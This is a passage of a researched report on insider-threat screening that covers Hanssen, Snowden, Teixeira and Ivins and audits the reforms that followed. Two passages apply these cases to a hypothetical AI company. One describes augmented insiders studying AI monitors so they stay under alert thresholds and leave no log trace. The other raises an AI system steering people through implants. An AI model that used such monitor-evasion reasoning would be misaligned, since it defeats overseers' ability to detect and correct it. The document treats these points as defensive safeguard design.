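In *Testimony of Kenneth H. Senser, Assistant Director, Security*, Senser told Congress that Hanssen's "legitimate" permissions were enough for him to use this system without breaking in. About 500 of the documents he opened should have had tighter restrictions, but many employees did not know how to apply them, or that they could. When a file was restricted, he could often learn a good deal from its open summary field. The search engine ignored certain words, such as "Secret", so he used his knowledge of the bureau's programs to think of better search terms.

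The system logged Hanssen's activity, and after his arrest the FBI used the logs to identify thousands of files he had opened. Before then, it reviewed logs only if someone had already alleged wrongdoing, so it could not use them to find new suspects.

Reading the records of employees' searches would have been a better screen than the polygraph. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in a given year 80 percent of spies search for their own names, and so do 2 percent of loyal employees, out of vanity or boredom. With one spy per 1,000 employees, that gives about 25 false alarms for each spy caught, compared with about 200 for the polygraph in the National Research Council's strict setting. A reviewer could then check each person's other searches, since hardly any loyal employee would also have looked up the footbridge where a Russian officer was about to leave $50,000.

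### The wrong man at the wrong agency

The FBI knew that somebody was betraying its sources. In 1985 and 1986, it and the CIA lost nearly every important source they had in the Soviet intelligence services. An FBI task force tried to work out who inside the bureau had known about two of them, but the bureau's records were too poor to establish this. The task force therefore investigated nobody, and in September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

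A joint FBI and CIA team later listed 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations but made no comparable list of FBI employees. After Ames's arrest, the FBI searched for a second mole and settled on a CIA officer named Brian Kelley as its suspect.

Kelley's own work had led to the unmasking of Felix Bloch, an American diplomat suspected of spying, according to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*. Hanssen then warned the KGB that Bloch was under investigation, and Bloch escaped prosecution. The FBI, however, theorized that only Kelley could have given the warning, The Washington Times (2011) reports.

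Kelley passed a polygraph. His lawyer told CBS News that investigators treated this as further evidence against him, because only a perfect spy could beat the machine. If so, their reasoning was wrong. The chance that a suspect is guilty, before any test, is an average of the chance if he passes and the chance if he fails, weighted by how likely each result is. So if failing would have made Kelley more likely to be guilty, passing had to make him at least slightly less likely to be.

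An FBI agent posing as a Russian then came to Kelley's door and offered to get him out of the country. The investigation left him suspended for 21 months, and the FBI told his daughter, who also worked for the CIA, that her father was a spy. Several senior FBI managers doubted that he was the right man but deferred to the investigators. The bureau sent the Justice Department a 70-page report written as though there was no doubt.

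The Inspector General, who does not name Kelley, thinks he was an understandable suspect at first, but that the team later became too committed to its theory to consider others. The FBI had information suggesting that the mole might be one of its own employees, but in this search it did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of them until it identified Hanssen.

In the spring of 1999, Hanssen came upon documents from the search for the mole, which FBI staff had uploaded to the case system by mistake. Within a day he had the name of the suspect, a CIA man. He decided to warn the KGB and "save" the man. That decision and his debts were the two reasons he went back to spying.

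Hanssen kept following the case. He read that the FBI had removed its surveillance devices from the suspect's home, and then saw that nobody was adding new documents. He concluded that the investigation was over and that the bureau might turn its attention to him.

In late 2000 the FBI obtained a recording of the mole talking to his Russian handler and identified the voice as Hanssen's. No internal safeguard had caught him. The bureau then offered him a senior job in computer security to bring him back to headquarters, where it could watch him more easily.

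### Character or opportunity

The Inspector General gives two explanations of the case that are hard to reconcile. The first is that Hanssen was no "master spy" and escaped detection because the FBI's internal security was so weak. He used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB and at one point suggested that it recruit his best friend. The second, from the same summary, is that the flaws and background he brought to the FBI probably mattered more to his first decision to spy than anything that happened after he joined.

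Both explanations could be true, since Hanssen's character could explain why he wanted to spy, and opportunity could explain why he was able to do it for so long. But the remedy depends on which was the main cause. The FBI should have screened applicants better if it was character, and watched its agents if it was opportunity.

Probably no test available in 1976 would have helped. Psychologists had questionnaires that could pick up low self-esteem, and a patient interviewer might have heard about his father, but neither could show that such a person would sell secrets. Suppose the FBI considers 10,000 applicants, of whom 10 would become spies. Suppose also that a tenth of the applicants share Hanssen's insecurity and love of espionage, and that these traits make a person ten times as likely to spy, which is a generous guess. Rejecting everyone with the traits would turn away 1,000 people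 and keep out about 5 of the 10 spies.

Hanssen would also have done well on most of what vetting did look for. His colleagues saw a married father of six who went to mass every day, hated communism, and had no trouble with drink, drugs or gambling.

The evidence for opportunity is better, though not perfect. Hanssen told investigators that if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, "I would never have done it". The claim is self-serving, but his behavior partly supports it, because he stopped in 1991 just as the risk went up. But in July 1993, the day after his father died, he walked up to a GRU officer in a parking garage, said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB, and tried to hand over a package. The officer refused it, and the Russian government lodged a protest. The FBI opened an investigation, which Hanssen followed on the bureau's computers, but it failed. A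 greater risk of detection seems unlikely to have deterred him that day.

Still, the FBI could have acted on the opportunities but could have done little about Hanssen's character. Even a correct theory of what was wrong with him in 1976 would have done little to help the people deciding whether to hire him.

### What the FBI had fixed by 2007

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General made 21 recommendations in 2003. Its follow-up report, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), found significant progress on most of them but gave no grades, so the grouping below is approximate.

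| Position in September 2007 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Largely carried out (7) | Involving Justice Department prosecutors; closer legal review of wiretap applications; rules for handling defectors; firmer management of spy cases; outside damage assessments; removing possible suspects from investigations; supervising staff on loan to other agencies |
| Well advanced (6) | Recruiting foreign sources; recording security violations; financial disclosure; polygraphs; extra checks on people with broad access; security inspections |
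| Agreed, but only recently (2) | A unit that does nothing but look for moles in the FBI; a senior post for a CIA or other outside officer |
| Incomplete (6) | A central file of damaging information about employees; thorough reinvestigations; computer monitoring; tracking classified documents; protecting information from human sources; security training |

The last row includes several of the measures that would have mattered most in Hanssen's case. The FBI still had no central place to put a report like Wauck's. It had one official instructor for the case system, who had not been able to train any field office in two years. It had also decided to concentrate on digital records, so someone could still walk out of the building with paper, as Hanssen often had.

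Financial disclosure was going better. About 10,000 employees were filing forms, and the FBI hoped to cover all 19,000 with access to the most sensitive intelligence by 2008.

By then, a second spy had gone through the reformed screening. Leandro Aragoncillo, a former Marine, had given secrets to Philippine politicians while working in the Vice President's office. In April 2004, when he was applying to become an FBI analyst, a polygraph examiner asked whether he had ever disclosed classified information to an unauthorized person. He said no and passed. His credit report showed large debts, but the reviewer wrote that it contained nothing pertinent.

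That November a colleague walked past Aragoncillo's desk and saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted on his screen. His group worked on terrorism, so she reported it the same day, mentioning that people had become more careful since Hanssen. The security officer replied that Aragoncillo's screen faced the room and that nobody would do anything improper in such a public place. The officer walked through the office a couple of times, noticed nothing unusual, and never considered checking the logs.

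In March 2005 another agency asked the FBI why Aragoncillo was interested in an immigration case. The FBI treated the matter as ordinary misconduct and did not look at his computer use until July. The logs showed that he had regularly searched for his own name and had downloaded or printed 106 documents unrelated to his work. The head of his office wrote that "we dropped the ball on this in a big way".

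The reforms had some effect, because a colleague recognized the danger and reported it at once. The logs also existed, but the FBI still depended on one official, who had completed all the required training, to decide whether a suspicion was worth a few minutes of checking.

### An insider who can study the safeguards

After passing the FBI's screening, Hanssen became one of the people who best understood its computers. He managed the New York office's counterintelligence database and built a system for searching internal memos. The secret cases he took to the parking garage in 1993 came from a system he had set up in an earlier job.

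The twelve implant recipients from the earlier scenario would have much more of this advantage, especially if the company used AI systems to monitor them. They could study how the monitor worked, guess which actions would trigger an alert, and stay just short of them. A recipient who did set off an alert might report it as a newly discovered flaw, as Hanssen did, and the company would struggle to tell whether this was true.

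Hanssen left an obvious trail because he believed, correctly, that nobody would follow it. He told the Commission that he probably would not have made the searches he did if the FBI had been monitoring its computers. Giving up those searches would have been a real loss, since he got most of the secrets he sold in his last period from that system. An augmented person might not need the searches. Hanssen worked out the state of a secret investigation from removed equipment and a file that had stopped growing. An augmented person who was much cleverer might learn as much from a canceled meeting or a slow reply, and leave nothing in the logs.

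A company could keep its investigation files on a system that implant recipients cannot reach and have people outside the program read the logs every week. Either measure would have made Hanssen's spying much harder. The company should assume that recipients will eventually work out what it is monitoring, and should prefer safeguards that still work once they know. A log that recipients cannot alter can still be used to detect file copying or password changes, provided somebody reads it, but bad advice would look like ordinary work in the log.

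## Edward Snowden's disclosures and the reforms that followed

Robert Hanssen hid his spying for two decades and said that a greater risk of detection would have stopped him. That risk does little to deter someone who plans to identify himself. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a huge collection of classified documents in 2013 and named himself as the source four days after the first articles appeared.

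The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). Committee staff worked on it for two years but did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid interfering with a possible trial. Instead, they spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received the documents, attacked the committee's summary in an essay for The Century Foundation. Neither the committee nor Gellman is neutral, since the committee oversees the agencies whose secrets Snowden took and Gellman published some of those secrets.

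### From a lobby desk to the NSA

Snowden got his first Top Secret clearance in 2005, for a job at the reception desk of a University of Maryland research center. The only negative finding in the investigation was that one woman did not recommend giving him access to classified information. A counselor he had seen recommended him without reservation, and he passed a polygraph. He soon moved to a contractor's job at the CIA, which hired him as a communications technician in August 2006.

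Snowden clashed with his managers almost at once. Within three months he complained to one of the CIA's ten most senior executives about the treatment of new technicians and asked the agency's inspector general to protect him from reprisals. On his first overseas posting, a supervisor recorded six counseling sessions about his behavior in about six months. In 2008 he asked to leave the post early, was refused, and flew back to Washington for medical appointments anyway.

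In March 2009 Snowden applied to an NSA contractor that Dell later bought. The NSA looked him up in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database, found nothing against him, and approved him a week later. About three weeks after the NSA's check, a warning about him appeared in the database, but the system did not alert the NSA. (The public version of the report blacks out its contents.) The House Intelligence Committee is not sure the NSA would have acted differently had it known. The CIA did act on the warning, refusing him access when Dell tried to assign him to CIA computer systems in 2010. Less than two years later he was a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii.

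### The 2011 reinvestigation

The government had another chance to learn about the trouble at the CIA when Snowden's periodic reinvestigation came due in late 2010. A private firm, U.S. Information Services, finished it in May 2011 and reported nothing derogatory.

After the leaks, the government's counterintelligence office reviewed the firm's work and called it "incomplete". The investigators had never verified Snowden's CIA employment or spoken to his supervisors there. He had reported a past security violation, and they took his word for what had happened. Their only character references were the two people he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

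A phone call to the CIA would probably have uncovered the counseling sessions and the unauthorized trip. They would have shown that Snowden was a difficult employee who sometimes ignored orders, as are many people who never leak anything. Even without predicting a leak, the NSA could have decided that such a person should not be an administrator.

Snowden's reinvestigation and his early 2012 polygraph could not have uncovered stolen documents, even if done perfectly, because both came before the mass copying, which began in July 2012 according to the committee's timeline. His first polygraph test was inconclusive, and he passed the second.

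### What an administrator could copy

To keep a network running, a systems administrator often needs access to files he has no reason to read. General Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had similar access in parts of the network, and most were contractors, according to The Washington Times (2013).

According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden's methods required no advanced computer skills. He began with two ordinary download tools already on the network for administrators, and wrote short scripts that fed them lists of page addresses. He then used his privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives. He also asked several colleagues for their security credentials to reach files he couldn't access himself. One of those colleagues later lost his clearance and resigned.

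The NSA's monitoring did not flag the copying, because Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files between servers. He got files out through a loophole in the physical computer at his desk. Most of the office was switching to terminals that kept everything on central servers, but he had asked for a hybrid setup, which was common and needed no special approval. When he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, in March 2013, his new desk had no such machine, so he drove 20 minutes back to the old one after hours.

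Alexander said in June 2013 that no red flags had gone up, according to Rappler. But a fellow administrator had noticed in 2012 that Snowden's personal drive was unusually full and had asked him why. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties, and the colleague understandably believed him.

### Disputed facts

The committee's summary calls Snowden "a serial exaggerator and fabricator". Gellman disputes most of the evidence for this, along with several other claims.

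| Subject | Committee's summary | Gellman |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the Army | He had shin splints, not the broken legs he claimed | Army papers record stress fractures in both shins |
| High school equivalency | He never earned it | Maryland records show he passed the test in 2004 |
| CIA performance reviews | He "doctored" them | He demonstrated a security flaw with permission, changing only the display |
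| NSA hiring test | He stole the answers | The claim is unproven, and he would hardly have needed them |
| Documents taken | More than 1.5 million | Officials could only guess at the number |
| Russia | He fled there | He was on his way to Ecuador when the United States revoked his passport |

The committee's full report, released in December 2016, three months after Gellman's essay, clarifies some of these points. It describes Snowden altering the review software by "manipulating the font", which sounds much closer to Gellman's version than to the summary's. A footnote mentions the reported diploma but adds that Snowden wrote online in 2006 that he did not have one. The committee has better support for its claim about his résumé, on which he called himself a "Senior Advisor" while working as a systems administrator.

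A more important dispute is whether Snowden tried to complain before he leaked. He told the European Parliament that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials. The committee found no record of this, and none of his co-workers or supervisors remembered him questioning whether US intelligence work was legal or moral. In April 2013 he emailed the NSA's lawyers to ask whether a training course was right to rank executive orders alongside statutes, but by then he had been copying files for nine months. One former colleague remembered him saying that the government had gone too far with surveillance, while another said he had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's mission.

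The committee says Snowden could have gone safely to an inspector general or to Congress. It acknowledges that the main whistleblower statute did not explicitly prohibit reprisals, but thinks a Defense Department regulation would have protected him. Gellman cites a Washington Post examination that found the claim of protection largely incorrect.

### Damage, and an unlawful program

The House Intelligence Committee's case against Snowden rests heavily on how much he took. By August 2016, the press had published or cited less than a tenth of one percent of the documents, or fewer than 1,500 if the total was 1.5 million. The committee says the great majority of the documents he took had nothing to do with privacy, and it doubts that even Snowden knows everything in them. A Defense Department review identified 13 high-risk issues. According to the committee's published highlights, eight involved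 military capabilities, and American troops would be in more danger if Russia or China had the information.

It is unclear whether they have it. The committee says Snowden has been in contact with Russian intelligence since he reached Moscow, and cites a Russian politician who said Snowden had shared intelligence. Snowden insists he has not shared the full collection with anyone.

The case for Snowden begins with the program described in the first article, under which the NSA collected the phone records of millions of Americans every day. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Seven years later, in *United States v. Moalin*, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that the program violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and said it may also have violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches (Berzon, 2020).

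The act let the government demand records only if it first showed that they were relevant to an authorized investigation. The government argued that everybody's records were relevant, because it needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered. The court ruled that the government had to show relevance before it collected the records. *Metadata Collection Violated FISA, Ninth Circuit Rules* (Hanna, 2020) notes that another appeals court had already rejected the government's argument, and that Congress largely ended the program after Snowden's disclosures.

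The defendants were four Somali immigrants convicted of sending, or conspiring to send, $10,900 to the militant group al-Shabaab. The court upheld their convictions because the phone records had not tainted the trial evidence. One of the program's defenders, the FBI's deputy director, had told Congress that the bureau could not have reopened its investigation without a tip from the NSA. But the judges read the classified record and found that the wiretap application had not needed the phone records. They wrote that any contrary impression from officials' statements was inconsistent with that record.

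The ruling is also relevant to the committee's complaint that Snowden bypassed the proper channels. A secret surveillance court had authorized the program in classified orders. If Snowden had complained internally, he would probably have heard that judges had already approved it. Arguably he should have tried anyway, but a complaint from a contractor in Hawaii is very unlikely to have ended the program.

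Snowden's exposure of the phone-records program is fairly easy to defend, but copying an enormous number of documents he could not have read and carrying them abroad is much harder. The ruling covers only the phone records, so it does not excuse his other actions.

### A leaker who was not for sale

In its public findings, the committee does not accuse Snowden of selling anything. Checks for debt or unexplained wealth might have exposed Hanssen, but they would have found little on Snowden.

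Snowden's motives may still have been mixed, though that doesn't affect whether the phone-records program was legal. In June 2012 he installed a software patch that crashed servers at several NSA sites, then copied a senior executive into an angry email exchange about it. A manager reprimanded him on June 22, and the mass copying began 20 days later. Snowden has said his breaking point was the director of national intelligence's testimony to Congress in March 2013, but he had started copying files eight months earlier and had contacted a journalist in December 2012. He also searched the drives of people who were deciding whether to hire him for another job, and it is hard to see how that served the public.

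A clearance investigation tries to establish whether a person is loyal and reliable. Someone could honestly pass and later conclude that loyalty to the country requires disobeying the agency. The investigator cannot know what that person will do then, let alone whether the person will be right. To judge that in 2012, the NSA's security staff would have had to anticipate a court ruling issued in 2020.

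The House Intelligence Committee directed the intelligence agencies to consider whether vetters should look for different signs in potential leakers than in traditional threats. One obvious sign would be criticism of surveillance. In an invented example, an agency has 1,000 administrators, one of whom will someday leak on principle, and 200 of them, including the future leaker, have told a colleague that surveillance goes too far. Removing all 200 would prevent the leak, but the agency would also lose 199 people who would have kept its secrets. The other 800 would learn to keep their doubts to themselves, and fewer people would be left to object through official channels if a program really was illegal.

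### Two administrators at the server-room door

An agency can restrict what one administrator does alone without having to predict what anyone's conscience will lead them to do. Soon after the leaks, NSA director Keith Alexander announced a "two-man rule" similar to the one for nuclear weapons. Administrators would need a second administrator present to access or move key information, and only two-person teams would be able to enter the locked server rooms. Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, quotes a news report that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

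The rule became part of Secure the Net, a campaign of 40 measures. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. Auditors for the Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven measures they considered especially important and reported their findings in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016).

| Measure | Auditors' finding, August 2016 |
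|---|---|
| Define levels of administrator access | Carried out |
| Count the administrators | Carried out |
| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly carried out |
| Require a two-stage login for administrators | Partly carried out |
| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not effectively carried out |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effectively carried out |
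| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not effectively carried out |

The auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks at three of them. The NSA could not show how many privileged users it had started with, because it kept the count in a spreadsheet it no longer had. It made some users reapply for their privileges, and the number of privileged users then rose steadily.

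File corruption had destroyed the NSA's list of people allowed to move data on removable media. In January 2014 the agency asked everyone who wanted this authority to apply for it. It received fewer requests than its unsupported estimate of the old total, so it recorded the reduction in authorized users as complete. The number of authorized users grew throughout the following year.

The NSA replied that it had needed to act fast, that no single measure could eliminate the risk, and that it was proud of its progress. The Department of Defense Inspector General agreed that the situation was urgent but thought the agency should still have worked out a strategy. This seems fair, since the agency had three years to do so by 2016.

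Even a perfect rule for server rooms would probably not have stopped Snowden, who worked over the network from his desk. The House committee thought that requiring two people for every transfer to removable media would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. Such a rule would depend on the second person asking questions. Several of Snowden's colleagues had given him their credentials, and a partner who knew that moving files was his job might have approved another transfer without questioning it.

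### Jack Teixeira

A decade after Snowden, another young computer specialist, Jack Teixeira, leaked secrets. He maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. In 2022 and 2023 he shared top-secret information, some of it about Russia's war in Ukraine, with a group on the social media site Discord. He was 21 when the authorities arrested him in April 2023. Sharing secrets with an online chat group does not look like an attempt to expose wrongdoing, so his case is less useful for studying principled defiance than for checking whether the government had learned to supervise people with an administrator's access.

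Teixeira received his clearance in 2021. About three years earlier, his high school had suspended him after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails, guns at the school and racial threats. A Pentagon official told CNN that this "clearly would have been a red flag". But Teixeira wrote in a 2020 application for a firearms card that the people vetting him already knew about the suspension. If so, they had the main damaging fact and cleared him anyway, whereas the investigators in Snowden's reinvestigation never collected the damaging facts. Clearing Teixeira may have been a defensible judgment about a teenager, and the incident pointed more toward violence than leaking.

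His unit later saw more relevant behavior. The Air Force Inspector General found that people there knew he was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). The investigation found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was passing it on. Continuous vetting would not have detected him reading material he had no reason to read, but his supervisors could have reported it.

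The inspector general blamed a lack of supervision and a common confusion about access. Teixeira's job gave him a legitimate account on JWICS, a top-secret network and one of the two from which Snowden had taken documents. Many people in the unit thought an account allowed them to read anything on the network, although the rules also required a "need to know", according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023). The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeants to colonels. It relieved the wing's commander and gave the intelligence group's mission to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

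Teixeira's case is weak evidence about the NSA's reforms, because he did not work there and any leaks the reforms prevented would have left no public trace. But the difference between maintaining a system and reading its contents was central to the Snowden case, and ten years later an intelligence unit was still confused about it.

### Obedience or good judgment

Suppose one of the twelve implant recipients from the earlier scenario becomes convinced that the company is hiding a dangerous flaw in an AI system it is about to release. Managers disagree and tell the recipient to drop the matter. A recipient whom the company chose for obedience would do so, but one chosen for good judgment might refuse to work on the release or send the evidence to a newspaper. The public would be lucky that somebody disobeyed if the recipient was right, but a mistaken recipient might expose the company's secrets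 needlessly.

Even a sincere complaint from an implant recipient might be unreliable, because an AI system could be steering the recipient through the implant. Judges were eventually able to check Snowden's complaint about the phone-records program against a statute and a classified file, but people without implants might have no way to check the recipient's complaint.

The company could reduce the problem by giving recipients more power to stop actions than to take them. Any recipient could refuse a task, delay a release for a fixed period, or take evidence to an outside inspector, but none could copy an AI system's files while acting alone. A mistaken objection would delay work but, unlike a mistaken leak, could be undone. This scheme would suit people with good judgment and make their errors less harmful.

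Going to an inspector would not help if the inspector had already approved the conduct, as the secret court had approved the phone-records program. The company would still have to decide whether it wanted a recipient who would accept the inspector's answer or one who might go public. It should put that decision in writing before it interviews anyone. Otherwise the interviewers may choose people who agree with them and treat that agreement as good judgment.

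## Bruce Ivins and the screening of scientists who handle pathogens

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who studied anthrax at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. His therapists thought he might kill people, but in July 2008 he was still cleared to enter the most dangerous laboratories, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him with the anthrax letter attacks of 2001. The Army could have learned much more about him than investigators could have learned about Edward Snowden, who had probably not yet planned to leak when they cleared him in 2011.

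### The letters and the flask

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organizations in New York and Florida. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators looked at more than 1,000 suspects, including Steven Hatfill, a former Fort Detrick researcher whom they later cleared. In 2007 genetic tests led them to a single flask of spores, labeled RMR-1029, which Bruce Ivins had created and maintained. Prosecutors were preparing charges against Ivins when he died on July 29, 2008, after taking an overdose of over-the-counter medicine. The department concluded that he had acted alone, but the case never went to trial.

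The department also had other evidence. Ivins had worked suspicious hours in his laboratory just before each mailing. The anthrax vaccine program he had spent his career on was in trouble, and a scare could revive interest in it. The letters came from a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, outside an office of Kappa Kappa Gamma, a sorority he had been obsessed with since his student days.

All this is circumstantial. The National Research Council, which reviewed the science at the FBI's request, reported in 2011 that scientific evidence alone, including the genetics, could not establish where the spores in the letters came from. It also found that the science did not support the Justice Department's claim that the mailer must have had "significant technical skill", according to the Associated Press (2011). The council did not review the psychological evidence or most of the ordinary detective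 work.

Security at Fort Detrick was also loose enough that someone other than Ivins could have taken the anthrax. *Secret Reports* (Gordon and Engelberg, 2011) describes two outside reviews from 2002. Under the rules the reviewers found, any researcher or temporary worker could have walked out with a few drops of anthrax, enough to grow more. The FBI had to rule out as many as 419 people.

The case against Ivins still looks fairly strong, but the lesson for vetting doesn't depend much on his guilt. Whether or not he mailed the letters, the Army let a man whose therapists considered him highly dangerous work with anthrax for years.

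### The records nobody read

In 2009 a federal judge authorized the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel to study Ivins's sealed psychiatric records. According to CBS News, its nine members were psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two officials of the American Red Cross, where Ivins had volunteered. *Insider Threat Behaviors in the Anthrax Mailings of 2001* (Saathoff, 2023), by the psychiatrist who chaired the panel, describes Ivins's long history of secret aggression.

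As a student in Cincinnati, Ivins fired guns inside university buildings and took a starter pistol to his thesis defense. Later, in North Carolina, he broke into a Kappa Kappa Gamma sorority house and stole its ritual books. For decades he harassed a fellow scientist who had belonged to the sorority. He revealed plans to kill people and acquired cyanide and bomb materials. In 2000 his therapist stopped treating him because she feared he would commit murder.

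The Army could have found out about some of this. During his clearance investigation in 1980, Ivins signed a form that allowed investigators to read his records, including those on his mental health, but they never did. On a 1987 form, he put question marks beside some of the questions, according to emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011), a critical blog post about the panel. NTI's *Risky Business*, which reports a talk by one of the panel's members, adds that he marked questions about depression and multiple personality disorder this way, and that nobody asked him what he meant. His therapists also sent letters, which went unread because of their "length and illegibility".

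The panel concluded that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented", as KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) reports. It also thought that Ivins's history should have kept him from getting a clearance. The second point is convincing, but the claim that somebody could have anticipated the attacks goes further than the evidence. The panel was judging in hindsight, and many patients describe violent fantasies and never act on them. No member of the panel believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). The Army could still have decided, without foreseeing an attack, that a burglar with plans to kill people should not work with anthrax.

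The panel is less useful as evidence that Ivins was guilty. Saathoff had long advised the FBI and proposed the panel himself, and he says the judge treated Ivins's guilt as already settled. An article in The Hospitalist objected that ethical guidelines warn against such double roles because they risk bias. Some of Ivins's colleagues still believed he was innocent. Saathoff replied that Ivins had hidden his obsessions from the people close to him, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. That may be true, but an innocent man would also have seemed innocent to his colleagues, so their belief should count at least slightly in his favor.

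### A letter from his own doctor

Before the attacks, Fort Detrick's scientists did not need a security clearance to handle dangerous germs. Most had one, but mainly so they could read classified documents, a former commander told NPR (WUWF, 2008). After the attacks the Army screened everyone, including people who had worked there for decades, and Ivins passed. In 2003, the year Ivins received the Defense Department's highest award for a civilian, the laboratory adopted an Army "biosurety" program that borrowed from the nuclear Personnel Reliability Program. It required regular medical, mental health and behavioral screening for people who worked in the sealed "hot suites."

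The new program relied heavily on scientists to report their own problems, and Ivins did not report his. In March 2008 he spilled anthrax on himself, went home and washed his clothes without telling anyone. The Army removed him from the hot suites and, by Saathoff's account, required a doctor's letter before he could go back. Ivins went to his own doctor and more or less dictated the letter. Saathoff concludes that doctors should not judge whether their own patients are fit for such work, because they find it hard to refuse someone they have treated for years.

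Unlike colleagues at the Bangor submarine base, who had kept quiet, some of Ivins's subordinates at Fort Detrick spoke up. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) notes that they reported his bizarre behavior and their fear of him, but nobody acted. His managers had presumably grown used to him. He kept his clearance until July 10, 2008, according to the ABA Journal's *Scientist Kept Security Clearance Even as He Became Lead Suspect*, and on that day he sat in on a briefing about a plague vaccine.

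### What tests can predict

The government calls the most dangerous germs and toxins "select agents". Since the attacks, anyone who wants unescorted access to them has needed a Security Risk Assessment, in which the FBI checks the person's name and fingerprints against criminal, terrorism and immigration databases. People fail if they have serious criminal convictions, use illegal drugs or have been involuntarily committed to a mental institution, among other reasons. Voluntary psychiatric treatment does not disqualify anyone, so Ivins would probably have passed until the summer of 2008, when he was involuntarily committed after threatening to kill people.

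After the FBI named Ivins, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside advisers, whether it should do more to screen scientists who handle dangerous pathogens. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) lists the qualities the board wanted in these scientists, including emotional stability, sound judgment and a lack of vulnerability to coercion. The board then looked for ways to measure these qualities.

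The board found little evidence that any of the usual assessments could identify a future insider threat. Psychological tests often detect major mental illness but are much worse at detecting subtler problems, and the board thought that identifying malevolent intent was "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". Credit checks were hard to interpret because the people who work with select agents range from graduate students to tenured professors, so the same debt could be a sign of poverty in one case and recklessness in another. The board also found no objective rule for judging reliability from any of these results.

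The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), written by a separate committee, reached much the same view. Many employers use "integrity tests", which ask applicants about their honesty and attitudes to theft. The scores predict ordinary misconduct such as stealing from an employer, but the committee knew of no research linking them to the kinds of acts that threaten national security. Personality questionnaires can pick up mental disorders, but studies of imprisoned terrorists find that mental illness is no more common among them than in the general population. So if Ivins mailed the letters, he was an unusual case, and a screen designed to catch someone like him could easily pass a mentally healthy person who stole spores for a cause.

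The committee was more hopeful about watching people at work. It cited research showing that people who commit such acts rarely do so on impulse, and that most give some sign beforehand. This is consistent with the poor record of tests, since a colleague may hear an actual threat, while anyone using a questionnaire has to infer what a person might do from their general traits.

### Why the board opposed a national program

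NSABB advised against a national reliability program for everyone who handles select agents. It thought that the evidence for such programs was too weak to justify the burden, and that the harm to research could be worse than the threat. Almost all of this work is unclassified, and much of it happens in universities. Talented young scientists could choose a field with fewer intrusions, or laboratories abroad could take over the research. The United States would then be slower to develop vaccines.

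The board also noted that pathogens are harder to guard than warheads. Most occur in nature, and a thief can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample, so counting vials is weak evidence that nothing was stolen. The board took this as a reason to doubt that a program modeled on the nuclear one would suit biology. It could equally be a reason to screen people more carefully, since locks and inventories offer less protection for pathogens than for warheads.

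The board preferred better management. It wanted laboratory heads to know their staff well, to telephone former employers rather than rely on letters of reference, and to make clear whom to tell about a worrying colleague, even a senior one. It also wanted the existing database checks improved. A two-person rule in laboratories had little support at the board's public meeting, according to NSABB's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability*.

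The board had good reason to doubt psychological tests, and it rejected them for lack of persuasive evidence. Its case for engaged leadership was weaker, resting largely on repeated recommendations from the people it consulted. The board had also received no briefing on what the anthrax investigation had revealed about reliability, so it could not consider the unread records or the doctor's letter.

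The board was also too quick to take comfort from the low failure rate in the database checks, which it read as a sign that institutions were already screening people well. The National Research Council gives the figures as 192 rejections in 31,349 applications, or about 0.6 percent. As its committee observed, this could mean that employers had already turned away unsuitable people, or that the check was too lenient. (Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won, so the check also made some mistakes in the other direction.)

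Peer reporting can work better than it did at Fort Detrick. The National Research Council describes an airline pilots' union committee where pilots can report a colleague who seems too stressed to fly. Its trained volunteers are independent of the airline, keep each case confidential and write nothing down. This must make it much easier to report a friend. But without records, it would be hard to connect incidents years apart, which the FBI failed to do with Robert Hanssen.

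### The case for stricter screening

*Lessons not learned* (Culp, 2013), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that microbiologists should face the same kind of scrutiny as scientists who work with nuclear weapons. Culp accused American microbiologists of playing down the threat from insiders. He compared them to the general in the film *Dr. Strangelove* who, after a rogue officer sends bombers toward the Soviet Union, says it is unfair to condemn a whole program for "a single slip-up". Culp has a point about consistency, because if the FBI was right about Ivins, an insider with anthrax has killed five people, while no insider is known to have set off an American nuclear weapon.

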